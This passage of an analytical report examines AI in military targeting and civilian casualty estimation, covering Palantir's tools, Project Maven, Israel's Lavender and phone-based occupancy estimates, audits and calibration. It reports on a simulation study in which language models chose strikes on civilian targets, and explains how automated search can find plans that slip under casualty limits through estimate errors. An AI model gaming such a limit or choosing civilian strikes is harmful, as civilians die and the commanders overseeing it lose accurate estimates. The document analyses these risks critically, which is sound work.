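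| System | What it uses | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir's Collateral Concern Check | The no-strike list and other data on nearby civilians | Its engineers' description |
| Project Maven in Somalia | Drone video | A journalist's book on its use, and Airwars' counts of the harm |
| Israeli targeting in Gaza | A limit on civilian deaths, and estimates of who is in each building | Interviews with soldiers and officials, which the military partly confirms |
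| The Pentagon's AI assistant | Data on civilians and guidance on protecting them | An official report to Congress |

### Searching for civilians near a target

Palantir's engineers described two of its tools in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* after demonstrating the software in Washington in 2025. One, the Collateral Concern Check, looks for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places within a user-selected distance of a proposed target. Users also choose which data sets to search and how many times to run the check, but the search always includes the global no-strike list.

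The second tool, Target Workbench, is an application for targeting staff that includes optional AI. The AI scans reports, photographs, videos and social media posts for signs of civilians, including people who are only passing through. An officer confirms or rejects each detection, and the confirmed ones can be used in later checks for collateral damage.

The tools help staff find out whether any civilians are within reach of the weapon, which staff have to know before they can estimate casualties. As the engineers describe them, neither tool forecasts the number of deaths. Searching for civilians this way would probably reveal some of the errors behind past disasters, but not others.

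| Earlier error | Could the search catch it? |
|---|---|
| A school missing from the no-strike list | Yes, if another data set shows it |
| Displaced families in the industrial zone at Hawija | Possibly, from phone data or aid workers' reports |
| Homes within reach of a secondary explosion | Only if the user searches far enough out |
| Children in West Mosul classed as passing through | The AI might detect them, but an officer could reject the detection |
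| An aid worker in Kabul mistaken for a militant | Probably not, because the search is for civilians near the target |

Palantir acknowledges that the no-strike list can be out of date, and searching it faster does not correct it. The extra data could help, but only if someone chooses data sets that are more current. For example, a recent map with a school on it would raise a concern even if the military's own database still listed the building as part of a naval base, as it did at Minab.

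The search distance also matters. A 100-metre search around the bomb factory at Hawija would have missed the residential area, which began about 150 metres away.

Extra data sets help most when they have different gaps. If three sources each list 60% of the occupied civilian buildings in a town and miss the rest at random, only about 6% of the buildings will be missing from all three. If the second and third sources are copies of the first, 40% will be missing, but staff will see three clear results for each of those buildings and may feel more confident than they should. A clear result can also mean that nobody has data on the area. Phone-location data, for example, will show few people where the network is down.

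David Deptula, the retired general who opposes casualty limits of zero, told the magazine that he embraces such tools but thinks they would not apply in a war with China, where planners might face tens of thousands of targets a day and the most important ones would be far from civilians. An unnamed Pentagon official replied that speed puts civilians at much higher risk, and that even a small reduction in harm would be worth pursuing. The number of targets is arguably a reason to use the search, since software can check thousands of places when people can't.

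The engineers did not say how often the tools find the civilians who are there. The Air Force could measure this by running the tools on old data for places where investigators have since established who was living there, such as the 103 sites that Khan and Gopal visited in Iraq.

### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven's image-recognition software reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars data to compare the two years before the software arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

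| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. One of Maven's aims is to find more targets, so it could have increased the number of deaths without making any strike more dangerous.

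The higher rate could also be due to chance. The rates correspond to about nine of the earlier strikes (one in seven) and about 32 of the later ones (slightly more than one in five). If the risk per strike had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time.

Other changes happened around the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors.

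Deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52, but these figures can't show whether Maven reduced or increased the toll, because the rules were also loosened. If the looser rules alone would have raised the toll to 0.65, Maven reduced it by a fifth. If the rules had no effect and nothing else changed, Maven increased it by a third.

The way researchers gathered the data may also have changed. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally collected much of the information on strikes before 2019, a period that covers all but the last year of the comparison. Airwars' total also depends on which strikes it attributes to the United States. The same page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely American strikes since 2007, while the minimum in Shabibi's comparison is 104 for four years, so the comparison probably includes strikes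 with weaker evidence of American involvement.

To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which Shabibi acknowledges makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role. Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence of Maven reducing harm, but this is much weaker than a finding that Maven increased harm. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the Somalia figures do not support that claim either.

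*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in which the software's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but that did not establish who was inside.

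Early versions of Maven often failed even at detection. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) reports tests in which Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, Maven identified them correctly only 30% of the time. These results are years old and probably understate what current versions can do.

The military's records of AI use may be incomplete. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify the targets of recent strikes in Iraq. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. But when Airwars and a British newspaper investigated, Central Command said it "did not know" about the use of AI in those strikes, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

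By 2026 the Pentagon was using AI on a much larger scale. Just Security quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to Maven workflows in the war against Iran. American forces fired more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The declaration is strong evidence that the Pentagon used Grok, but "contributed to workflows" could mean anything from summarising reports to ranking targets.

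*Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council, argues that AI now generates targets faster than people can validate them. In Iran the pace was about one target every three minutes. Keeping up would have required 21 people on duty at all times if each target took one person an hour to check, and more than 200 if it took ten hours.

### A limit on civilian deaths in Gaza

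The clearest public example of civilian harm estimates being used to limit strikes comes from Gaza. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 Israeli soldiers and officials. On 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, the military allowed mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 people in each air strike. Previous limits ranged from zero to five, according to Israel Hayom (2024), and senior commanders sometimes approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew could endanger more than 100 civilians.

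Firstpost also reports that the military removed its limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk each day. From November 2023 it tightened the rules again and halved the number of civilians officers could endanger in each attack on a low-level target. Removing the daily limit may have mattered as much as raising the limit per strike, because without it the total depends on how many targets the military can find. If officers may endanger 20 people per strike, 100 strikes can endanger 2,000.

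+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, an investigation with the news site Local Call, reports that the Israeli army's Lavender system flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army let officers adopt its lists without checking them thoroughly. According to The Conversation, +972 has also reported on Habsora, which identifies buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy?, which alerts the military when a targeted man returns home.

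In the text held by the AI Incident Database, two of +972's sources said that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender marked. Other accounts differ on the numbers and on which targets they applied to, but all the accounts describe a large increase. Air & Space Forces Magazine, for example, describes a Washington Post investigation that reported an increase from one civilian to 15 for each high-level militant.

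Misidentified targets would add to civilian deaths. Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of press reports, reports that Lavender had an error rate of 10% and that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target. If one in ten of the men Lavender marked was not a militant, strikes that killed the marked man would each kill an average of 0.1 more civilians than estimated, not including any error in counting the people around him.

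To apply a limit, officers also needed to know how many people were in each building. Just Security explains that the military had split Gaza into 620 sectors of a few city blocks each. Software compared phone and Wi-Fi activity in each sector with prewar levels to estimate the share of residents who remained. Officers then assumed that the same share remained in every building:

estimated occupants = prewar residents × (current activity ÷ prewar activity).

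If activity in a sector had fallen by three quarters, a building that used to have 40 residents would get an estimate of ten.

This is an improvement on assuming that everyone has stayed, but it can be right on average across a sector and still badly wrong about individual buildings. Suppose a sector has ten buildings with 40 residents each, and the 100 people who remain are sheltering in two of them, 50 in each. The formula gives ten people for each building, so all ten fall within a limit of 20, but a strike on either occupied building would endanger 50 people.

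The estimate is especially likely to be too low if the military waits for a man to come home before bombing his house. His return suggests that his family is still living there, but the formula reduces the household by the share of neighbours who have left. If three-quarters have left, a family of eight would count as two people. Power cuts can also lower the estimate. If half the people who remain can't charge their phones, the estimate will be half what it should be, unless officers correct for this.

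Fortune (2024) reports that +972's sources said some systems often misjudged how many other people were in a building. Outsiders can't measure these errors from death tolls alone, because they also need the estimates for individual strikes. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, a note on the Times's use of its data, refers to 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The military may have accurately estimated the deaths in some of these strikes and accepted them under the loosened rules, but estimated far too few in others.

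The Israeli military told the Times that it had changed its rules but that its methods "adhere to the rules of law", according to The Forward. It also said that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. In response to reports about Lavender, the military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviews targets carefully before strikes. It has also said that human analysts make the final decision.

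Both sides agree that the rules changed but disagree about how much the military relied on AI. A human analyst could correct a wrong occupancy estimate only with better information, such as surveillance of the building, but the Times found that the military often relied on the phone model instead of extensive surveillance.

### What automated search does to a limit

A limit becomes weaker if software can keep looking for a plan that satisfies it. Suppose a commander accepts no more than five expected deaths, and every way of striking a target would kill ten people. Each estimate has an independent 20% chance of wrongly coming out at two. If the software tries n options, the chance that at least one passes is

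1 − 0.8ⁿ.

With five options, this is 67%. The table also shows the chances if each estimate is wrong only 5% of the time.

| Options tried | 20% chance of error | 5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% |

Trying more options can cancel out the benefit of more reliable estimates. Reducing the error rate from 20% to 5% makes little difference if the software also tries 20 options instead of five. At Hawija, staff spent hours reworking the plan for one target by hand. A program could change the weapon, fuze, aimpoint and time of day and recalculate the estimate in seconds. Officials have said that Maven helps choose weapons, but it is not publicly known whether any military uses software to search for plans with estimated casualties below a set limit.

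As with the optimizer's curse, only errors that vary between options add to this risk. One plan might pass because the analyst wrongly assumes a workshop is empty at night, and another because a small change of aimpoint puts a building in the outer half of the radius.

Searching can also find plans that really are safer. Suppose a target has ten possible plans, one that would kill two people and nine that would each kill ten, and each estimate has a 20% chance of giving the wrong one of those two figures. On average, 0.8 safer plans and 1.8 deadlier ones would pass. The plans that passed would kill an average of about 7.5 people each, which is fewer than ten but almost four times the estimate. A commander shown only a plan that passed would also need to know how many others the software had tried, because an estimate of two deaths is weaker evidence that a plan is safer after 20 attempts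 than after one.

### The Pentagon's AI assistant

The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes the center's AI assistant as a prototype that helps staff analyse data about civilians during operations. This purpose is narrower than press reports suggest. Turse describes the assistant as a way to accelerate assessments, which could mean deciding whether past strikes killed civilians. The center built the prototype by adding its own knowledge base to AskSage, an AI platform that the Army already used. The center also worked with a company to test a version connected to Maven.

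During an Army exercise called Scarlet Dragon, the test version of the assistant cut the time staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97%. The Department of War gives no figure for accuracy, so the staff may have made more mistakes or fewer. The center had found that military exercises generally represented civilians unrealistically, which makes a good result in an exercise weaker evidence of how the assistant would perform in a war.

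Three Army corps then asked for enhanced versions to improve their targeting and other decisions. The center separately developed a layer of civilian data for Maven's maps, which targeting staff can use. These tools could therefore affect estimates made before a strike, and could make those estimates better if the data are current, because a map that shows a school is more useful to a planner than guidance on how to protect schools.

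The Department of War does not list the contents of the assistant's knowledge base. That same year, the center wrote ten guidance notes and collected its training materials in a library, so the knowledge base may consist mostly of documents like these. The assistant can't draw on the planned database of civilian harm because the Pentagon stopped that project before finishing it.

The military may later also use AI to analyse harm after strikes. A study that the center commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, recommended this for large wars. AI summaries of old files could easily mislead. A program that read the 1,300 files from Iraq and Syria could correctly report that the military judged about 85% of the allegations non-credible, and a commander might take this to mean that 85% were false. But reviewers closed more than half of the non-credible cases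 because they found no matching strike in an unreliable log.

### Language models in simulated wars

Militaries are also considering language models that suggest what to attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three commercial models, since overtaken by newer ones, in 90 simulated crises. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three actions from a menu of 30. Half of these actions were strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets.

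| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 |

Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target a casualty value. The mean casualty value of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

These values are much higher than a forecast for a typical strike. For each type of target, Drinkall searched a database of armed conflict, picked the three deadliest events he could clearly match to that type and averaged their death tolls. Railway stations received a value of 30, based on events that killed 61, 18 and 12 civilians. If those were the worst of 100 attacks on stations and the other 97 killed one person each, the average for all 100 would be less than two. A system that used these values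 as forecasts would reject many strikes that would kill few people.

Drinkall calls the values upper bounds and intends them only for comparing models. But the method exaggerates the danger of some targets more than others, so even these comparisons can mislead. The value of 210 for hospitals depends heavily on one event with 471 deaths, and it is more than twice the value of 100 for religious gatherings. Using the median of the three events instead would make both values 100. The paper also gives refugee camps a value of 86 in the main text but 64 in the appendix.

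The finding that models sometimes attacked civilian targets does not depend on the casualty values, but Drinkall acknowledges that it may depend on the menu, because offering so many strikes could have encouraged aggression. The experiment also included no comparison with human players. The menu described the harm from attacking hospitals or homes in words, without giving a number of deaths, so the experiment does not show whether a model would choose differently if the estimated death toll were two rather than 200.

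## Four ways an AI system could treat the estimates

The designers of a targeting system have to decide what it does with the military's estimates of civilian harm. It could use them unchanged, correct them with data from past strikes, or replace them with its own forecasts. The designers could also keep AI out of the forecast, the decision or both. A military could combine these approaches, for instance by letting software correct the estimates but not approve strikes.

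### Using the estimates unchanged

The simplest design uses the worksheet's number wherever the system needs a figure for civilian harm, such as when it compares weapons or checks a plan against a limit. The Pentagon came close to defending this approach in 2021, when it said it did not need statistics on how its software performed in operations. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* notes that some countries already computerise the estimate, and that their commanders use it as one source of information when judging proportionality.

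A single official number makes it easier to hold people to account, because the analyst, the commander and any later investigator can all look at the same worksheet. If a model produced a second number, someone who wanted a strike to go ahead could pick the lower one. The worksheet's blast radii also come from weapons tests, which engineers can repeat, whereas data on deaths from real strikes are patchy. And the commander still has to make the legal judgment about whether the expected harm is excessive.

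Software would repeat the known errors faster and make them look more authoritative. Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, argued in 2022 that AI used in targeting will amplify a military's existing norms and processes, and that operators are unlikely to question them during a battle. The ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it. It adds that when several systems contribute to one decision, an error in one can spread through the whole process.

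Suppose strikes expected to kill no civilians kill 0.6 on average. A staff that handles 20 such strikes a day will fail to foresee about 12 deaths. If software lets the same staff handle 200 a day, they will fail to foresee about 120 deaths and have a tenth of the time to question each estimate.

Defenders of this approach can reply that the software did not create the error and that consistent errors are easier to find. A program can save every estimate with its inputs, which would give researchers the records they have lacked. But this helps only if someone compares the estimates with outcomes and acts on the result, and the military would then no longer be using the estimates unchanged.

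Automation could also remove an informal safeguard. Before the Hawija bombing, the Dutch official with a veto knew that the risk to civilians might be greater than estimated. He did not stop the strike, but another officer might have. A program that uses only the estimate has no basis for discounting it. How much this matters depends on how often officers now discount the estimates, which outsiders do not know.

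### Correcting the estimates with outcomes

Larry Lewis, the best-known advocate of correction, has called since 2010 for comparing estimates with outcomes. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, wrote that militaries still did not calibrate their models on operational results. Both worked for CNA, a nonprofit research organisation whose clients include the Pentagon, according to CNA's *Civilian Harm Mitigation*.

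A correction needs a fair sample of outcomes, which a random audit can provide. Suppose auditors draw 200 strikes at random from all those with an estimate of zero, investigate each one equally carefully and find that 40 killed civilians. The rate is 40 ÷ 200, or 20%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.055,

or about 5.5 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 14.5% and 25.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many strikes. The margin barely depends on how many strikes the military carried out in total, unless the auditors visit a large share of them.

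CNA tracked a similar rate in Afghanistan, dividing the number of strikes that harmed civilians by the total number of strikes. In January 2011 its analysts noticed the rates rising for several types of operation. Lewis and Ilachinski report that the analysts alerted the international force's headquarters, which changed its operations, and that the rates then fell. This shows that a military can act on such figures during a war. However, the rates came from the force's own records, so they would have missed harm that a thorough random audit could find.

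To correct the estimates, auditors also need the number of deaths. Suppose 30 of the 40 deadly strikes killed two people each and the other ten killed 14 each. That makes 200 deaths in 200 strikes, so the corrected estimate for a strike like these is one death instead of zero. The margin is about 0.4 either way. The average is less certain than the rate because it depends heavily on a few strikes. If one of the harmless strikes had killed 100 people, the average would have been 1.5.

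### Adjusting by type of strike

One correction for every strike would be too crude. If half the audited strikes hit buildings and 30 of those were deadly, the rate for buildings would be 30%, while the rate for the other strikes would be 10%. Engineers can fit a separate correction for each type:

corrected estimate = a + b × original estimate.

Without the constant a, an estimate of zero would always stay zero. If audits of buildings in towns gave a = 0.8 and b = 1.1, an estimate of zero would become 0.8 and an estimate of five would become 6.3. For vehicles on open roads, a and b might be 0.1 and 0.5, which would cut an estimate of five to 2.6. Where the errors do not follow a straight line, engineers can use isotonic regression, which replaces each estimate with the average outcome for strikes with similar estimates. It also ensures that a higher estimate never gets a lower corrected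 value.

Narrow categories soon run out of data. If auditors have visited only five strikes on bridges, which killed an average of two people, a single bad strike may explain the whole figure. As with the optimizer's curse, engineers can move the average for a small category towards the average for all strikes:

adjusted average = overall average + n ÷ (n + k) × (category average − overall average),

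where n is the number of audited strikes in the category. The constant k is larger when outcomes vary widely within categories and smaller when the categories really differ from each other. With an overall average of 0.5 and k = 20, the five strikes on bridges count for a fifth, and the adjusted figure is 0.8. With 80 audited strikes and the same average of two, it would be 1.7.

### Showing a range

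The system could show commanders a range instead of a single number, but a narrow range can leave out the deadliest strikes. In the audit, a range of "0 to 2" deaths would have been right for 95% of strikes, though the other 5% caused 140 of the 200 deaths. It would be more useful to tell the commander that strikes like this one kill one person on average, that 80% kill nobody and that 5% kill about 14 people each.

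Even a good correction is seriously limited because it applies to a whole category. It would add the same 0.8 deaths to a building that a drone has watched for a week and to one that nobody has looked at since the war began. It also can't identify which building on a target list is really a school. Lewis and Ilachinski found that about half the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan involved troops mistaking civilians for a military target. A correction can allow for such mistakes on average, but someone has to check the targets to prevent them.

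Supporters can answer that an uncorrected estimate of zero is also the same for both buildings. Engineers can add details such as the age of the latest images to the correction, provided auditors have visited enough strike sites to measure the difference those details make.

### What auditors need on the ground

Getting the records for an audit is harder than doing the calculation. Auditors need a complete list of strikes with accurate coordinates, and the estimate for each strike as it stood when the commander approved the strike. Some of the coordinates in the log from the war against Islamic State were on the wrong side of Mosul.

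Investigators need safe access to the sites, interviewers who speak the local language, and a way to find families who have moved away. They should arrive before residents clear the rubble. Because low estimates can lead to less thorough searches, investigators should not know the estimate for the site they are visiting. They also need to agree beforehand on who counts as a civilian.

Khan and Gopal's survey of 103 strike sites in northern Iraq shows that strike sites can be audited once the fighting has moved on. If a team of two needed three days for each site, auditing 200 sites would take 1,200 person-days, or 12 weeks for 20 people.

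Auditors will be unable to reach some sites, and they should not replace these with easier ones. Suppose they visit 160 of the 200 and find 32 deadly strikes, which is again 20%. If none of the other 40 strikes killed anyone, the rate for the full sample is 16%. If all 40 did, it is 36%. The unvisited sites create more uncertainty than the sample size does, and they may well be more dangerous than average, since heavy fighting keeps investigators away.

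A military that controls no ground, as in Yemen in 2025, would have to rely on local investigators such as Mwatana's. They could visit randomly chosen sites if the military gave them the coordinates, but it might refuse while the war continued.

### Why a correction can fail in the next war

The ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose their value once a conflict begins, because each side keeps changing its tactics to surprise the other. A correction to the estimates depends on the same kind of data. If fighters move from barracks into apartment blocks, or residents flee a city they stayed in during the last war, the old relationship between estimates and deaths no longer holds.

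Suppose a military learns from strikes in a crowded city to add one death to each estimate of zero. If it then carries out 1,000 strikes on warships, each with an estimate of zero, and they kill 50 civilians in total, the corrected estimates will be 20 times too high. A correction learned at sea would make estimates in a city too low, with far worse results.

The correction can also become too high within one war, because it may change which strikes commanders approve. Once they see higher estimates for buildings, they may approve strikes only on the buildings they have watched longest. Those strikes will probably kill fewer people than the ones in the audit. Auditors therefore have to keep drawing new samples. The ICRC similarly wants developers to retest a system whenever reviews of its use in conflict show that it does not perform as expected.

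This is a good reason not to treat an old correction as settled. It is a weak reason to go back to the original estimates, because they depend on population tables and assumptions about behaviour that can also go out of date. At the start of a new war, planners could use corrections from the most similar earlier strikes, widen the ranges and begin auditing as soon as investigators can reach some of the sites.

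### Replacing the worksheet with a model

A model that replaced the worksheet would use everything known about a planned strike, from the weapon to recent images of the neighbourhood, to forecast the chance of each possible death toll. Engineers would train and test it on deaths established by independent investigators rather than on the military's own estimates or counts. Lewis and Goodman, who favoured using machine learning, wrote in Just Security that wide-area sensors could supply better data on where civilians live and move, but they did not propose abandoning the official method.

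AI systems are already very good at forecasting events with clear outcomes. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular contests in which a team of AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. The scores below, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), are the bots' average lead over the professionals in points per question. A negative score means the professionals did better.

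| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap between the professionals and the bots is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. On another test, ForecastBench, AI has probably caught up with the best human forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

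In the Metaculus contest, the professionals nearly tied with a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, according to Wilson. Organisers can tell which bots are good because the correct answers become known. One question in the spring round was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, a figure the company publishes within days of the quarter's end.

Militaries can seldom check their forecasts of civilian harm against what happened, because investigators rarely visit the sites of strikes and a refused strike has no outcome. A military could therefore have an excellent forecasting model and be unable to tell it from a mediocre one.

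Too few strikes have been verified to train a detailed model from scratch. But a general model that already forecasts well may only need testing, and the 200 audited strikes could be used for that. Suppose the model is given only what planners knew beforehand and sorts the strikes into 100 with higher risk and 100 with lower risk. If 35 strikes in the first group and five in the second killed civilians, the model has found differences in risk that the worksheet missed, since the worksheet's estimate was zero for all 200.

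The test would have to exclude strikes that might be covered by news reports in the model's training data, and include strikes from the kind of war where the military intends to use the model. Until the model passed, the military could run it alongside the worksheet without showing its forecasts to the people approving strikes, so that the forecasts could not affect which strikes went ahead.

Opponents would still object that a commander can check a worksheet line by line but may be unable to find out why a model forecasts six deaths. That loss matters, particularly if a court later asks what the commander relied on. It would be a reason to keep the worksheet for the record even if the model's forecasts were more accurate.

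### Alerts about civilians

AI can also reduce civilian deaths without forecasting how many there will be. Lewis and Ilachinski drew on CNA's reviews of about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia, Yemen and elsewhere. In most of the cases they reviewed, nobody had anticipated the harm when approving the attack. They proposed four kinds of alert as a promising start.

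| Alert | What the software would look for |
|---|---|
| People arriving | Anyone who moves into the area around the target |
| Changes since the estimate | Differences between the images used for the estimate and newer ones, such as extra vehicles near a building |
| Swapped targets | Signs that the vehicle now being followed is not the original one |
| Protected symbols | A red cross, red crescent or similar emblem |

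Each alert is meant to prevent a mistake the analysts had seen repeatedly. For example, drone operators often zoom in just before firing, which makes it harder to notice someone walking towards the target. An infrared camera can make a red cross hard to see. In some "double tap" attacks in Afghanistan, the second strike hit people who had come to help after the first, because the estimate for it was inadequate. Australian forces have already run field experiments on recognising protected symbols.

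Lewis and Ilachinski argue that tools like these might have helped avert the August 2021 strike in Kabul that killed an aid worker and nine others. An alert that people were arriving could plausibly have drawn attention to the children, though it would not have shown that the aid worker was innocent.

RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) makes a related case that foundation models, large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks, could fill gaps in human attention that lead to civilian harm. It cites a training exercise in which a team analysed social media, found a planned ambush and directed troops away from it. RAND wants the Pentagon to use the same kind of analysis to find risks to civilians.

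The great advantage of an alert over a forecast is that people can often check it on the spot. If the software reports a person by the gate, the operator can look at the gate. The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose civilians arrive late in 50 of 1,000 strikes, and the software catches 90% of these but also raises an alarm in 10% of the other strikes. It will give 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones. Crews may start to ignore the alarms if two in three are false, but delaying 95 strikes by a minute or two seems well worth it for 45 chances to spare someone.

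CNA's collection is well suited to designing alerts because it shows how civilians came to harm, but it would be a poor basis for forecasting because it leaves out strikes that harmed no civilians. Alerts also don't correct the estimate, so a military would still need audits to find out how many people its strikes kill when there is no alert.

Lewis and Ilachinski doubt whether militaries want such tools enough to buy them. They had not seen any military seek a capability because it would reduce civilian harm. Precision weapons do reduce that harm, but militaries acquired them to hit targets more effectively.

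### Keeping AI out of the forecast or the decision

Some proposals to restrict AI in targeting would bar it from forecasting civilian harm, leaving analysts to make every estimate with fixed tables and their own judgement. Others would let AI gather information or even forecast deaths, but not approve a strike or decide that the expected harm was acceptable. Most critics are mainly concerned with AI's role in these decisions.

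The ICRC accepts that AI may help commanders avoid harming civilians, and suggests tools much like CNA's alerts. But it says a person must determine whether an attack is lawful, using all the information reasonably available and not just the machine's output. It also thinks militaries should ask whether to use AI for a task before asking how, and that they may have to exclude some uses altogether, most clearly the control of nuclear weapons. Where they do use AI, it wants them to restrict it to tasks for which they have rigorously tested it. Software that relies on casualty estimates nobody has compared with real deaths would have difficulty meeting that standard.

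ICRC (2026) calls for new binding rules on weapons that select and attack targets themselves, and warns that using AI in targeting risks eroding existing legal limits. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, wants rules that would prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for life and death decisions and require states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use.

Other critics object to the numbers themselves. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), an article by Jessica Dorsey in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues that relying too much on computational models can displace the judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. If a screen shows an estimate of four civilians harmed and a limit of five, the strike may look acceptable before anyone has asked whether it is necessary. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing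 Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilians could become less protected as states substitute probabilistic outputs for legal assessment.

Dorsey argues that militaries should measure the same kinds of harm before and after a strike so that they can learn from the difference. Someone can therefore support calibrated forecasts and still oppose using them to settle the legal question.

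The obvious objection to excluding AI is that people made the errors. Human analysts left secondary explosions out of the method, and human planners classed the children in West Mosul as passing through. American forces also used casualty limits long before they had Maven. Removing AI from the forecast would change none of this, and it would remove a tool that might have caught some of the errors. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes a related argument that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the ban on attacking civilians, and it disputes the standard to which they hold these weapons.

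The reply is convincing about the accuracy of a single forecast but does not address the number of strikes. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes a week that kill an average of 0.6 civilians each, or 60 in total. If AI reduces the average to 0.4 but allows 300 strikes, 120 civilians will die each week. Whether the extra strikes are justified depends on what they achieve, which forecasts of civilian harm do not measure, however accurate they are. Slow human review limits how much harm a flawed method can do.

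People can also refuse to do what the rules allow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, the retired general Houston Cantwell describes escorting an army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when it came under fire from a town. He could lawfully have bombed the buildings the fire came from, but he and his wingman decided not to because the bombs would have destroyed neighbouring buildings and the fire did not seem to be hurting anyone. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and dealt with the attackers. One story is little evidence of how often pilots show such judgement, but a system that only compared an estimate with a limit probably would not have waited.

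A total ban on AI in the forecast therefore seems hard to defend if a tested tool would find families that analysts miss. The case for keeping AI out of the decision is much stronger. But the person deciding needs enough time to disagree with the AI's forecast, or their approval is what the ICRC calls a "human rubber stamp".

### Which mistakes are worse

If an estimate is too low, a commander may approve a strike that kills civilians he would otherwise have spared. Overestimating the harm can stop a lawful strike, and people elsewhere may die as a result. Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because some strikes required complete certainty that no civilians would be harmed. He also asked how many people had died because the Taliban leader Mullah Omar escaped after the decision not to attack him in 2001.

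Nobody can answer that question with any confidence. The deaths from a strike happen at a known place, but estimating the deaths that result from not striking requires guessing what the enemy would have done. Those deaths can still be real, but they are easy to exaggerate or ignore.

Extra caution does not always protect civilians either. Lewis and Ilachinski describe how forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots after a few of these shots had harmed civilians. Troops then had fewer ways to warn drivers approaching a checkpoint, and overall civilian harm rose.

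The choice of correction depends partly on how bad each mistake is. Suppose the designers of a system decide that each death the forecast misses is w times as bad as each forecast death that does not happen. The single number with the lowest average cost is then the one that the death toll stays at or below in a share

w ÷ (w + 1)

of strikes. Applied to the audit of 200 strikes, this gives very different answers.

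| Weight on a missed death (w) | Share of strikes covered | Best single forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 2 |
| 39 | 97.5% | 14 |

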